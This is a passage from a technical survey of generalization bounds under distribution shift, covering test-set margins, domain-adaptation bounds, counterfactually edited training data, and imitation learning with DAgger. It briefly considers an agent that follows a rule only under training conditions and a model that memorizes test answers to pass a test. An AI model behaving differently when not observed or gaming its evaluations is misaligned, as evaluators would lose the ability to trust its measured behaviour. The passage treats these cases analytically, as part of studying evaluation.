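| The drug sets Z to 1, approximate grounding (sampled) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The drug sets Z to 1, close proxy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90% of patients have Z = 1 | −0.56 | −1 |
| Z changes in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |

The limits for the proxy can never be positive, because they subtract 1 from a probability, even though they look only slightly worse than those for exact grounding. The assumption guarantees that the proxy usually registers a real success, but it doesn't restrict how often the proxy counts a failure as a success. An agent with such a proxy might therefore prefer a treatment that always fails. The observer would also need an upper limit on these false successes to rule out any decision.

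### Fairness and harm in the agent's world model

Training behaviour, however much of it an observer sees, leaves some questions about an agent's world model open, such as whether the expected utility for a person would have been different if that person had belonged to another group. If the expected utility is 0.7, Theorem 5 of Bellot and colleagues allows any difference from −0.7 to 0.3, and some world model attains each extreme. The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so behaviour cannot show that the agent's model treats the groups unequally, or that it treats them almost equally.

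This is a question about outcomes inside the world model, so measuring feature influence would not answer it.

Behaviour gives more information about harm, defined as the probability that a patient would have done well under the alternative treatment but does badly under the chosen one. In the medical example, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so choosing treatment 0 harms between 20% and 60% of patients. The true figure is 40%, because patients of types 1 and 2 would have benefited from treatment 1.

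These limits follow from elementary probability, but the formula printed as Theorem 6 uses the chosen treatment's success rate where the failure rate belongs. If both treatments always worked, the printed formula would give the harm as 100%, when it is actually zero.

### If the assumptions about the agent fail

Bellot and colleagues cite two theoretical arguments for treating an agent as if it had a causal world model. First, if an agent's preferences between interventions satisfy certain axioms of rationality, a causal model can represent those preferences. Second, an agent that performs well across enough different environments must, in the limit, act according to a causal model of them. They also cite experiments on language models. One model, trained on moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board and used it to predict legal moves in new positions.

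The Othello result shows less than the theorems require. A network can keep track of a board without having one consistent set of causal rules for every decision and intervention. If an agent's choice depended on the wording of a patient's record, for example, there might be no single preference gap to bound. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed consistency may be unrealistic for some systems. Their causal models also exclude feedback loops, and their bounds ignore the error from limited data.

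Training choices alone do not establish grounding either. The medical system's choice of treatment 1 suggests that its model ranks treatment 1 higher, but not that the model's success rates are 60% and 40%. The observer also needs outcomes for every decision in every relevant situation. If the system had always chosen treatment 1, the data would contain no outcomes for treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues therefore assume some exploration during training, and consider grounding most plausible for agents trained by reinforcement learning in the environment in question.

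The assumption of near-optimal choice is easier to relax. If an agent reliably rejects a decision only when the alternative is better by some margin, the lower limit on the preference gap must exceed that margin, instead of zero, to rule the decision out. In the example with two hospitals, the limit of 0.20 rules out treatment 0 for an agent that always picks the better option, but not for one that may ignore differences of up to 0.3.

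If the agent has no coherent world model, or its choices fall short of optimal by an unknown amount, it may take a decision that Theorem 1 rules out. The negative results still hold, because dropping these assumptions can only add to the set of agents that could have produced the observed behaviour. For example, an observer who cannot rule out treatment 0 when assuming the agent is coherent and optimal cannot rule it out without those assumptions either.

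Other knowledge about the agent could make it more predictable. Bellot and colleagues mention training an agent never to take actions that count as harmful, whatever their expected utility. If the medical system had a fixed rule against treatment 0, the observer could exclude that treatment after any shift. But a system that refuses treatment 0 only under training conditions would behave the same in training as one that always refuses it, so the observer would need evidence beyond its training behaviour that the rule is unconditional.

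## How a sample from the shifted distribution tightens the bound

A developer who can collect inputs from the shifted distribution no longer has to rely on training behaviour alone. If the inputs are labelled, the developer can keep them out of training to estimate the shifted error directly, or add them to the training set, which changes the model the learning method returns. Unlabelled inputs show only how the inputs have changed, but the developer can still use them to estimate a divergence or reweight the training data.

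### Testing on labelled cases

Suppose the developer draws n cases from the shifted distribution, labels them and finds that the model errs on a share ê′(h). If the model was already fixed, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|e′(h) − ê′(h)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043. If the lender tests the model "feature 1 or feature 2" on 1,000 redrawn applicants and finds 250 mistakes, the model's counterfactual error is between 20.7% and 29.3%, with 95% confidence. The total variation bound only excluded errors above 45%. The test requires no divergence, joint error or assumption of covariate shift, and its margin does not depend on the size of the hypothesis class.

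The limit is tighter when the model makes no mistakes on the test. A model with error rate p gets all n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−pn). This upper bound falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. So with 95% confidence, a model that makes no mistakes on n cases has an error rate of at most about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 cases.

A small sample can expose a high error rate. The faulty model has only a 4% chance of getting all 11 redrawn applicants right. On the training distribution, where it errs 5% of the time, it takes 59 cases to bring the chance of a perfect score below 5%.

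The result covers only the distribution that supplied the test cases. If the applicants change again, the lender can apply the earlier bounds starting from the tested distribution. A further shift with a total variation distance of 0.05, for example, adds at most five percentage points to the error.

### Why the test cases must be new to the model

The calculation fails if the developer used the test cases to choose the model. Suppose 1,000 models all guess at random, and the developer picks the one that does best on 100 test cases. That model typically gets about 66 right. Hoeffding's inequality for a single model gives a margin of 13.6 points, so the developer would conclude that the model's error is below 48%, when it is actually 50%.

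The remedy is the same as for training data. For K candidate models, replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(2K/δ) makes the limit hold for all of them at once. With 1,000 candidates and 100 cases, the margin is 23 points. No such correction helps if the model can memorize the test cases and their answers, because it can then get them all right, whatever its error on other inputs. Repeatedly repairing a model until it passes the same test causes a milder version of this problem.

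### Cross-domain bounds for a language model

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, computed both kinds of guarantee for a four-billion-parameter language model. They trained it by rewarding answers that an automatic check confirms, such as programs that pass their tests. They trained separate versions on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries.

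A PAC-Bayes bound covers new problems from the training distribution. It replaces the count of functions with a penalty for the length of the chosen model's description. To keep that description short, each version's changes to the original model were compressed into 3,984 numbers, each with five possible values. The mathematics version was trained on 456,285 problems, and its changes take up 7,726 bits. Its guaranteed accuracy is about 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy.

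The guarantee for a different domain has no penalty for length, because the test problems played no part in choosing the model. With n problems and k sampled answers to each, the guaranteed accuracy is the measured accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√k)·√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

Zhu and colleagues used 4,096 problems and 64 answers to each, which gives a margin of 2.4 points at 95% confidence. Independent testing therefore gives a smaller margin with less than 1% as many problems. The 1/√k term, which allows for the randomness of the answers, is unnecessary. The average scores on the 4,096 problems are independent observations with the right expected value, so applying Hoeffding's inequality once to them gives a margin of 1.9 points.

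All 12 combinations of training domain and test domain gave non-vacuous bounds, and nine of the guaranteed accuracies exceeded the original model's accuracy. Training on mathematics transferred best. The version trained on it had a guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy. The worst result came from training on database queries and testing on mathematics, where the guaranteed accuracy was 4 points below the original model's accuracy. Every version trained in another domain had a guaranteed accuracy below 13% on database queries, so some of these non-vacuous bounds are still weak.

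Each guarantee holds separately at its stated confidence. For all 12 to hold at once with 95% confidence, the margin would have to be 3.1 points. The test problems were drawn at random from existing collections, so the guarantees cover average accuracy on those collections. If some of the problems were already in the original model's training data, accuracy on newly written ones could be lower. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds do not hold in a new domain without labelled data from it.

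### Adding shifted data to the training set

Now suppose the developer adds labelled cases from the shifted distribution to the training set, so that they make up a share a of it. The mixed distribution gives input x the probability (1 − a)·p(x) + a·p′(x), which is at least a·p′(x). No input can therefore be more than 1/a times likelier under the shifted distribution than in the mixture, even if it never occurred in the old data. An input whose density ratio was r now has the ratio

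r / (1 − a + a·r).

The table shows the effect of mixing counterfactual cases into the two-feature example. The faulty model is "feature 1 or feature 2".

| Share of counterfactual cases | Maximum density ratio | Faulty model's error on the mixture | Chance that 20 cases show no mistake | Maximum ratio if the features always agree in the old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5% | 36% | infinite |
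| 10% | 3.57 | 7% | 23% | 10 |
| 20% | 2.78 | 9% | 15% | 5 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 15% | 4% | 2 |

Multiplying the second column by the third gives 25% in every row, so mixing does not tighten the ratio bound for this model. Mixing still helps because the faulty model makes more mistakes during training, so the learning method is more likely to reject it.

Mixing in counterfactual cases also limits how much a feature's influence on the model can differ from its influence on the labelling rule. The second theorem of Sen and colleagues bounds this gap by e(h) + e′(h), where e′(h) is the counterfactual error. If half the cases are counterfactual, this sum is twice the error on the mixture, so a model with 1% error on the mixture has an influence gap of at most 0.02, however strongly the features were correlated in the old data.

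The cap of 1/a does not by itself make the old data useful. Suppose the labelling rule is one of the 16 functions of two features, and the chosen model fits all 1,000 training cases. The bound for a perfect fit limits its error on the distribution it was trained on to (ln 16 + ln 20)/1,000, or 0.58%, with 95% confidence. Multiplying by the maximum density ratio gives these limits on the counterfactual error:

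| Training data | Limit on the counterfactual error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 old cases | 2.9% |
| 900 old and 100 counterfactual cases | 2.1% |
| 100 counterfactual cases alone | 5.8% |
| 1,000 counterfactual cases | 0.58% |

The second limit uses the actual ratio of 3.57. If the features had always agreed in the old data, the ratio would be 10 and the limit would rise to 5.8%. That is the same limit as for the 100 counterfactual cases alone, so the 900 old cases would not tighten the bound.

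### Weighting old and new examples

When new examples are scarce, the developer can give each of them more weight than an old one. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimizes

w·ê′(h) + (1 − w)·ê(h),

where w is the total weight on the new examples. They prove that the expected value of this weighted error differs from the shifted error by at most (1 − w)·(½d + λ), where d is their divergence and λ the joint error. The more weight the new examples receive, the less the distance between the distributions matters.

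More weight on a few examples also means more sampling error. For a class of |H| functions, n old examples and m new ones, Hoeffding's inequality limits this part to

√( w²/m + (1 − w)²/n )·√( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2 ).

The table adds the two terms for 16 functions, 10,000 old examples, 100 new ones and 95% confidence. A distance of 0.40 corresponds to the two-feature example, where ½d is 0.40 and λ is zero.

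| Weight on new examples | Total if ½d + λ = 0.12 | Total if ½d + λ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (old examples only) | 13.8% | 41.8% |
| 0.01 (every example counts equally) | 13.7% | 41.4% |
| 0.1 | 13.2% | 38.4% |
| 1 (new examples only) | 18.0% | 18.0% |

The trained model's shifted error exceeds the lowest in the class by at most twice the total. At the smaller distance, a weight of 0.1 is close to the best choice. At the larger one, the bound is lowest when training ignores the old examples, even with 21 new ones. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) gives a similar rule from Ben-David and colleagues for infinite classes. Under that rule, all the weight goes on new examples once their number reaches the VC dimension divided by the square of the distance term. In tests on sentiment classification, Ben-David and colleagues found that intermediate weights did better than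 using only old examples, only new ones, or counting every example equally.

Wu, Manton and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic analysis for transfer learning*, replace the size of the class with the mutual information between the trained model and each training example. This measures how much the model depends on individual examples, and it should vanish for a stable learning method as the sample grows. For losses between 0 and 1, what remains of their bound on the gap between the weighted sample error and the shifted error is

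(1 − w)·√(KL/2).

In the two-feature example, a weight w of 0.1 leaves 0.39, no matter how many examples there are. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest moving w towards 1 as the sample grows, provided that the number of new examples grows too. For small samples, they suggest counting every example equally.

They also warn that KL is infinite, and the bound vacuous, when the label is a deterministic function of the input. That is true if the labelling rule changes on inputs that occur in training, but not in general. In the two-feature example, labels are deterministic and follow the same rule before and after the shift, so KL is 0.368 nats. For cases where KL is infinite, Wu and colleagues derive a version of the bound that uses total variation.

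### How much a new example is worth

Bounds that add a distance term can greatly undervalue old data. In the two-feature example, the weighted bound is lowest without any old examples, although in the calculation for a perfect fit, 900 of them reduced the limit from 5.8% to 2.1%. The distance term allows for functions that do well on one distribution and badly on the other, even when the data have already ruled those functions out.

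Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) make this objection in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* and propose a different measure. Suppose the lender's later applicants are spread evenly over the younger half of the training ages, and the correct age limit lies in the middle of that half. Age limits at the bottom and top of that half disagree on every later applicant but on only half of the training applicants, so ½d is 0.5. Yet the density ratio never exceeds 2, so any model's shifted error is at most twice its training error, and both can approach zero with enough training data.

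Their measure compares *excess errors*, meaning a function's error minus the lowest error in the class. The *transfer exponent* ρ is the smallest number for which some constant C satisfies

(shifted excess error)^ρ ≤ C·(training excess error)

for every function in the class. If the same function is best on both distributions, a bounded density ratio and noise-free labels give an exponent of at most 1. In the two-feature example, ρ is 1 and C is 5. If the features always agree in training, "feature 2" has no training error but a counterfactual error of 50%, so no finite exponent exists.

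Let v be the VC dimension of the class. With noise-free labels, n old examples and m new ones, the best achievable excess error is, up to constants and logarithms,

the smaller of (v/n)^(1/ρ) and v/m.

For example, suppose a model has to learn the age limit from training data in which applicants just above the correct limit are rare. A wrong limit that affects 10% of later applicants affects only 1% of training applicants, and one that affects 1% of later applicants affects only 0.01% of training applicants. The exponent is then 2, so 10,000 training examples are worth about 100 later ones, and a million are worth about 1,000. The exponent from the later distribution to the training distribution is 1. A symmetric distance such as total variation cannot express this difference.

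If the labels are noisy, two further exponents between 0 and 1 describe how quickly the learner can tell a slightly wrong function from the best one. Call them β for the old data and β′ for the new, with 1 as the easiest case. The general rate is the smaller of

(v/n)^(1/((2 − β)ρ)) and (v/m)^(1/(2 − β′)).

Apart from v, the n old examples are then worth n^((2 − β′)/((2 − β)ρ)) new ones. If the old labels are clean, the new ones are noisy and ρ = 1, this can be as high as n², so 100 clean examples could be worth 10,000 noisy ones. Hanneke and Kpotufe give controlled laboratory data as an example of old data that may be better than noisy data from the field.

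A learner can achieve the best rate, up to constants, by using only the old sample or only the new one. Which one to use depends on ρ and the noise, which the developer does not know. Training a model on each sample and comparing the two on held-out new cases is generally not precise enough, because the comparison's error shrinks only like 1/√m. Hanneke and Kpotufe instead keep every function whose error on the new sample is not clearly higher than the lowest error there, then choose the one of these that fits the old sample best. This achieves the better of the two rates, up to logarithmic factors, without an estimate of ρ.

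A lower bound shows that no method can guarantee a much better rate. For every learner, there is a pair of distributions with the given exponents for which the excess error is at least a constant times the rate, with probability at least about 2%. This bound is for the worst pair, so a particular problem may be easier.

The value of old data is more limited if the best function changes. For predictions of a number by a weighted sum of v features, *Help Me Help You* (2024) proves that the expected excess error can be as large as a constant times

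the smaller of v·σ²/m and ε₀,

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and ε₀ is the largest shifted excess error that the best function for the old data may have. The number of old examples does not appear. In the proof, the old data are the same for every possible correct answer, so even an unlimited supply cannot identify the right one.

The rates are also derived for a developer who has already chosen one class of functions. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (2023) shows that when the learner must also choose between classes, no procedure can always match the rate available to someone who knows the distributions, and the gap can be arbitrarily large.

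### Buying old or new labels

Hanneke and Kpotufe apply their rates to a developer who can buy more labels from either distribution. With noise-free labels and ρ = 2, reaching an excess error of 1% takes about 100·v labels from the shifted distribution or 10,000·v from the training distribution. Buying training labels is then cheaper only if each costs less than a hundredth as much as a label from the shifted distribution.

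The procedure does not require the value of ρ. It spends equal amounts on old and new labels and doubles the budget each round. It stops when the new labels alone guarantee the desired error, or when every function that fits the old labels about as well as the best one also nearly agrees with that best function on a large set of unlabelled new inputs. The total cost is within a logarithmic factor of the cost of buying only the cheaper kind of label in the right amount.

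When the two features always agree in the old data, the functions "feature 1" and "feature 2" both fit that data but disagree on half of the unlabelled counterfactual inputs. More old labels cannot remove this disagreement, so the procedure continues until it has enough new labels. The stopping rule for old labels also assumes that the best function for the old data remains the best after the shift, and the unlabelled inputs cannot confirm this. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe their procedures as theoretical.

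### Estimating the divergence from unlabelled inputs

Developers often have many unlabelled inputs from the shifted distribution. Ben-David and colleagues note that no one can accurately estimate total variation from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, but that the divergence for a class with a finite VC dimension v can be estimated. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, their result implies that

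½d ≤ ½d̂ + 2·√( (2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ),

where d̂ is the divergence between the samples. For v = 10 and 95% confidence, the last term is 28 percentage points with 10,000 inputs from each distribution and 3.4 points with a million.

One way to compute such a divergence is to train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from counterfactual ones. In the two-feature example, the best classifier labels an input counterfactual whenever its features disagree. It is wrong on 10% of training inputs and 50% of counterfactual ones, and 1 minus the sum of these error rates gives the half-divergence of 0.40. A worse classifier underestimates the divergence, as a weak critic does.

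Unlabelled inputs can also help estimate the density ratios used to reweight the labelled training data. Even with exact ratios, reweighting makes an error estimate less precise. In the two-feature example, 1,000 reweighted training cases give about as precise an estimate of the faulty model's counterfactual error as 158 labelled counterfactual cases.

Density ratios are hard to estimate when inputs have many features. *Domain Adaptation* (2009) therefore chooses weights that minimize a divergence restricted to the hypothesis class. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) chooses weights for old and new points together, but estimating some quantities in its bound requires labels for the new points.

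### Entropic projection

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, also avoid estimating the full density ratio. Their method chooses a list Φ of quantities, such as whether an applicant's income falls in a certain range. It then reweights the labelled training cases so that the average of each quantity matches its average among the unlabelled shifted inputs. Of all the weights that achieve this, it uses those with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal weights. The weight of a case x is proportional to

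exp( ξ·Φ(x) ),

where ξ contains one number for each quantity. The best ξ minimizes a convex function, so it is quick to compute. Keeping the weights close to equal prevents a few cases from dominating the estimate.

The method relies on two assumptions. First, every disagreement between two functions in the class can be written as a weighted sum of the quantities in the list Φ, plus a constant. Matching the averages then makes the divergence between the reweighted and shifted distributions zero. Second, the joint error of those two distributions must be small, because under the first assumption the estimated error differs from the true shifted error by at most this joint error.

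For decision trees, the full list would need an entry for every region any tree could create, which is impractical. Amoukou and colleagues instead divide each feature, and the model's output, into ten ranges and match the share of cases in each. Because this matches features one at a time, it ignores most combinations.

In the two-feature example, each feature is "yes" half the time before and after the shift, so matching the features alone leaves the training examples equally weighted. For a model that outputs "feature 1 or feature 2", the share of "yes" outputs rises from 55% to 75%. Matching that share as well gives each of the four feature combinations a total weight of 0.25, and the estimated error is 25%, which is correct. A model that outputs feature 2 outputs "yes" half the time in both distributions, so the examples stay equally weighted and its estimated error is 10%, when the true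 figure is 50%. Matching how often the features agree would correct this, but the developer would have to know that this combination matters.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on tables of personal, financial, medical and census data, using boosted decision trees as the models. They created 292 covariate shifts by splitting data sets by the values of one feature. The method's estimates were off by an average of 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on how much the shift changed the model's error. When they also changed the share of positive labels, the estimates were off by 3.1 to 6.4 points. The method was usually more accurate than the alternatives, though not in every group of shifts.

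They also used census data from different states and years to test natural shifts. Where the model's error rose by 24 to 34 points, the estimates were off by 5.5 points on average, compared with 16 to 19 points for three other methods. (Error here means the average difference between the predicted probability and the label.)

The weights can also help improve a model. Amoukou and colleagues trained corrections to the original model on a separate set of labelled cases and compared three versions of that set. The table gives the average relative improvement on shifted data.

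| Type of shift and rise in the original model's error | Old labels, equal weights | Old labels, entropic weights | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, 0 to 11 points | 9.3% | 10.7% | 11.9% |
| Inputs and labels shift, 21 to 27 points | 8.5% | 8.9% | 42.1% |
| Natural census shift, 14 to 24 points | 12.9% | 13.9% | 27.4% |

Under covariate shift, reweighted old labels did nearly as well as new ones. When the relation between inputs and labels also changed, reweighting the old labels improved the model by less than half a point more than weighting them equally, while new labels improved it by 42%. The developer cannot determine from the unlabelled inputs which of these situations applies.

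## Choosing which shifted inputs to label

Labels for shifted inputs can be expensive, so a developer needs to choose which inputs to label. A few hand-picked cases can show which of several candidate rules is right, but only if the right rule is among the candidates. For example, a lender can learn whether income or age determines the decision by labelling one applicant for whom the two rules give different decisions. A random sample doesn't require a list of candidates, but it usually takes more labels.

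### Redrawing a suspect feature

Theorem 2 of Sen and colleagues limits the gap in a feature's influence by the sum of the training error and the counterfactual error. Their training algorithm therefore adds labelled counterfactual cases to the training set. Each round has four steps:

1. The program measures every feature's influence on the current model.
2. An auditor who knows the subject picks a feature whose influence looks too high or too low.
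3. The program draws a batch of training inputs and redraws that feature in each one.
4. An expert labels the batch, and the program adds it to the training set and trains a new model.

The process ends after a fixed number of rounds, or when the influences stop changing much. If the auditor's suspicion is wrong and the labels for the redrawn inputs do depend on the feature, retraining preserves its influence.

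As printed, the algorithm redraws from the training set, which includes earlier batches. If the auditor picks several features in turn, some later inputs have more than one redrawn feature, so the batch no longer follows the counterfactual distribution of a single feature. Redrawing from the original data would avoid this. The developer could then test the current model on each batch before training on it. If the model labels all 200 cases in a batch correctly, its counterfactual error is at most 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

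Sen and colleagues tested the algorithm on census data. They trained one model on the full data and treated its outputs as the correct labels. They then used a random rule to remove some cases, which created artificial correlations, and trained a second model on part of what remained. The algorithm added 200 labelled cases to the second model's training set in each of 20 rounds. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

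They compared three ways of choosing the cases. With logistic regression, redrawing the feature whose influence differed most between the two models brought the second model's influences close to the first's. Redrawing a random feature had the same effect more slowly. Adding ordinary cases from the reduced data hardly changed the influences, although it used as many labels. Training on redrawn cases also lowered the error on the full data without raising it on the reduced data. The influences of decision trees and random forests showed a similar trend. The paper presents all these results as curves, without numerical values.

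The labeller in these tests was itself a model, so it could easily label any input, even an impossible one. The fastest method also picked features by their influence on the labeller, which a real auditor would have to guess. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that labelling inputs far from the data may require real experiments. For example, a lender might have to lend to applicants it would normally reject and wait to see whether they repay.

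### Editing a case until its label changes

A program cannot simply change the sentiment or genre of a film review, so Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to rewrite each review so that its label changed, for example from negative to positive. They had to keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes.

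The two-feature example shows why this can work. An editor who has to reverse the label changes feature 1 and leaves feature 2 alone. If the features agree in 90% of the original cases, they agree in 10% of the edited ones. Mixing equal numbers of original and edited cases gives each of the four combinations of feature values a probability of 25%, which is the counterfactual distribution. This holds however strong the original correlation was, and nobody has to identify feature 2 as a possible problem.

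Kaushik and colleagues collected revisions of about 2,400 film reviews and trained models on 1,707 of the original reviews and their revisions. The table gives the accuracy of a support vector machine that uses word frequencies and of BERT, a pretrained language model.

| Training reviews | Word frequencies, original reviews | Word frequencies, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
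|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The word-frequency model trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones. It had learned that "horror" goes with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. Editors left such words in place, so in the combined data each appeared equally often with both labels and no longer predicted the sentiment. Training on twice as many original reviews barely helped.

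Training on the edited reviews also improved accuracy on unedited text. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of model on product reviews, Twitter posts and reviews of local businesses. In 14 of the 15 combinations, training on 1,700 original and 1,700 edited reviews gave higher accuracy than training on 3,400 original ones. For BERT, the gain was about four or five percentage points.

In a second task, a model had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A model given only the second sentence was right 69% of the time after training on the original data, because the wording of that sentence often indicated the answer. After training only on revised pairs, it was right 32% of the time on the original test set, no better than always giving the same answer.

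Workers took about five minutes to revise a review and four to revise a sentence, and received $0.65 per revision. Data collection cost $10,778 in total.

### Why narrow edits limit the gain

An editor usually changes only one of the features that could reverse a label. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe a picture caption about a lady whose two children are eating pizza. The sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from the caption. An editor can reverse the label by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears with both labels, so the model may learn to ignore it, even though changing "two" to "three" would also have reversed the label.

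They analyse this effect in a linear model with some reliable features and some unreliable ones, which together carry equally strong signals in training. Suppose the edits cover a share a of the reliable signal. Measured as the average squared difference from a model that uses only the reliable features, the error after training with edits is

(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)),

compared with 1/6 after training without them. Edits therefore do more harm than good if they cover less than half of the reliable signal. Joshi and He give the threshold as about 0.77, but this does not follow from their stated assumptions.

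They also sorted real edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples. The table gives the accuracy on edits of three types.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

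Training a model on one type of edit helped it with that type but often left it worse on other types than training on unedited examples did. In a question-answering task, however, training on pairs with replaced words also improved accuracy on several other types.

For a fixed number of examples, including more types of edit raised accuracy on sentence pairs from a different collection, but collecting more edits did not add enough new types. Training on edits worked better than training on the same amount of unedited data only below about 2,000 examples. Edits can also strengthen a misleading correlation. Workers often created contradictions by inserting "not", and models trained on the edits did worse on sentences that contain a negation but are not contradictions (49.6% accuracy on one such test, compared with 57.5% after training on unedited data).

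In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) likewise found no advantage in adding edited examples over adding a similar amount of unedited data. If an edit takes as long as writing a new example, they see no obvious value in paying crowdworkers for edits to use in training. Looser edits may do better. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews more freely, and training on the results beat training on human edits in some settings.

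These studies used much smaller language models than those of 2026. In Joshi and He's tests, edits slightly raised BERT's accuracy on the different collection but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Joshi and He suggest that stronger pretrained models already learn from ordinary examples what the edits would have taught them.

The case for using edited pairs as tests is stronger. The word-frequency model was 80% accurate on original reviews but 51% accurate on revised ones, a fault that testing on original reviews alone would have missed. But the edits follow the workers' habits, and BERT could tell revised reviews from original ones 77% of the time, so a score on edited cases does not estimate the error rate in use.

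### Inputs that the model's own actions bring about

When a model acts repeatedly, its earlier actions affect its later inputs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies models that learn to copy an expert, such as a program that learns to steer a go-kart in a racing game from a person's steering. The expert stays near the middle of the track, so the training data contain few examples of how to recover from the edge. A small mistake can take the model to the edge, where it is more likely to make another.

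Suppose the model errs with probability ε at each step in the situations that the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. The chance that it leaves the expert's path at all is at most Tε. Leaving the path can cost at most T if each step costs at most 1. Hence

model's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the model would average 0.1 mistakes per run if it stayed in situations familiar to the expert. If its first mistake causes a mistake at every later step, the average is 4.9, which is within the bound of 10.

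The shifted distribution here depends on the model, so nobody can collect it before a model exists. Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The developer first trains a model on an expert's demonstrations of the task. The model then takes control, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the correct action. The developer adds these labelled situations to all the earlier data, trains a new model and repeats the process, then keeps the model that does best in validation. In early rounds, the expert can also take control part of the time, so that a poor model does not spend the whole round in situations that a better one would never reach.

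Let ε now be the average error of the best available model over all the situations collected. Let u be the largest extra cost of a single wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With enough rounds, and a training method that meets certain conditions, at least one of DAgger's models satisfies

model's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε + a constant.

If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows with T instead of T². If one mistake ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than the one for ordinary training.

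In the racing game, adding more laps by the human expert did not improve a model trained only on demonstrations, because most of the laps were alike. DAgger used about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds its model never fell off the track. In the platform game Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A model trained on its demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of how to get free. DAgger's models also got stuck during training, but the expert labelled those positions with the right action. DAgger's models travelled about 3,000 units on average through stages about 4,250 units long.

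### When expert demonstrations may be enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that demonstrations alone can be more effective than the T² bound suggests. They train the model by minimizing the sum of −ln q over all steps, where q is the probability that the model gives to the expert's action. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the class of |H| possible models contains one that copies the expert exactly. With n complete demonstrations, the trained model's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

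8R·ln(2|H|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where R is the largest possible total reward. If each step is worth up to 1, R equals T, and the bound grows in proportion to T. With 1,000 possible models, 10,000 demonstrations of 100 steps each and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.85 out of 100.

The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. The model and the expert visit the same situations until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control. Moving from the expert's situations to the model's therefore does not increase this probability, and a disagreement lowers performance on a run by at most R.

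Older analyses bounded the per-step error, which falls roughly like ln|H|/n, and multiplied it by T to cover a mistake at any step. Foster and colleagues prove that their training method makes the probability of any mistake in a run fall at about that rate, so the extra factor of T disappears. The T²ε bound still applies when only the model's per-step error ε is known.

The improvement requires that |H| not grow with the length of the task, which is plausible when one network chooses the actions at every step. If each step has its own model, ln|H| grows with T and the T² dependence returns. DAgger can then do better if mistakes are recoverable. The improvement can also disappear if no model in the class copies the expert exactly. The kart's linear controller probably could not reproduce a person's steering perfectly, so DAgger's success there does not contradict the new result. If the expert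 acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed may again grow with T², even when the expert can label the situations the learner reaches.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, scaling total rewards so that R did not grow with T. The learner's shortfall did not increase significantly with task length. It did increase with length in a task that required closing sequences of brackets in the right order, where longer sequences needed a more complex expert.

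Foster and colleagues also construct a case in which choosing what to explore helps far more than demonstrations or DAgger. Two candidate experts behave almost identically, but a situation that neither ever enters would reveal which one is correct. A learner that deliberately enters it identifies the expert after a few attempts. DAgger never enters it, because its models only imitate the expert. They call the example somewhat contrived, but the lender is in a similar position when mismatched applicants never apply.

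These guarantees cover only the shift that the model's own actions cause. If the kart always turns left when a red sign appears, demonstrations on that track do not show whether the model follows the sign or the road. The model could then fail on a track without signs, and neither Foster and colleagues' bound nor DAgger's covers that failure.

### Labelling a random sample of cases in use

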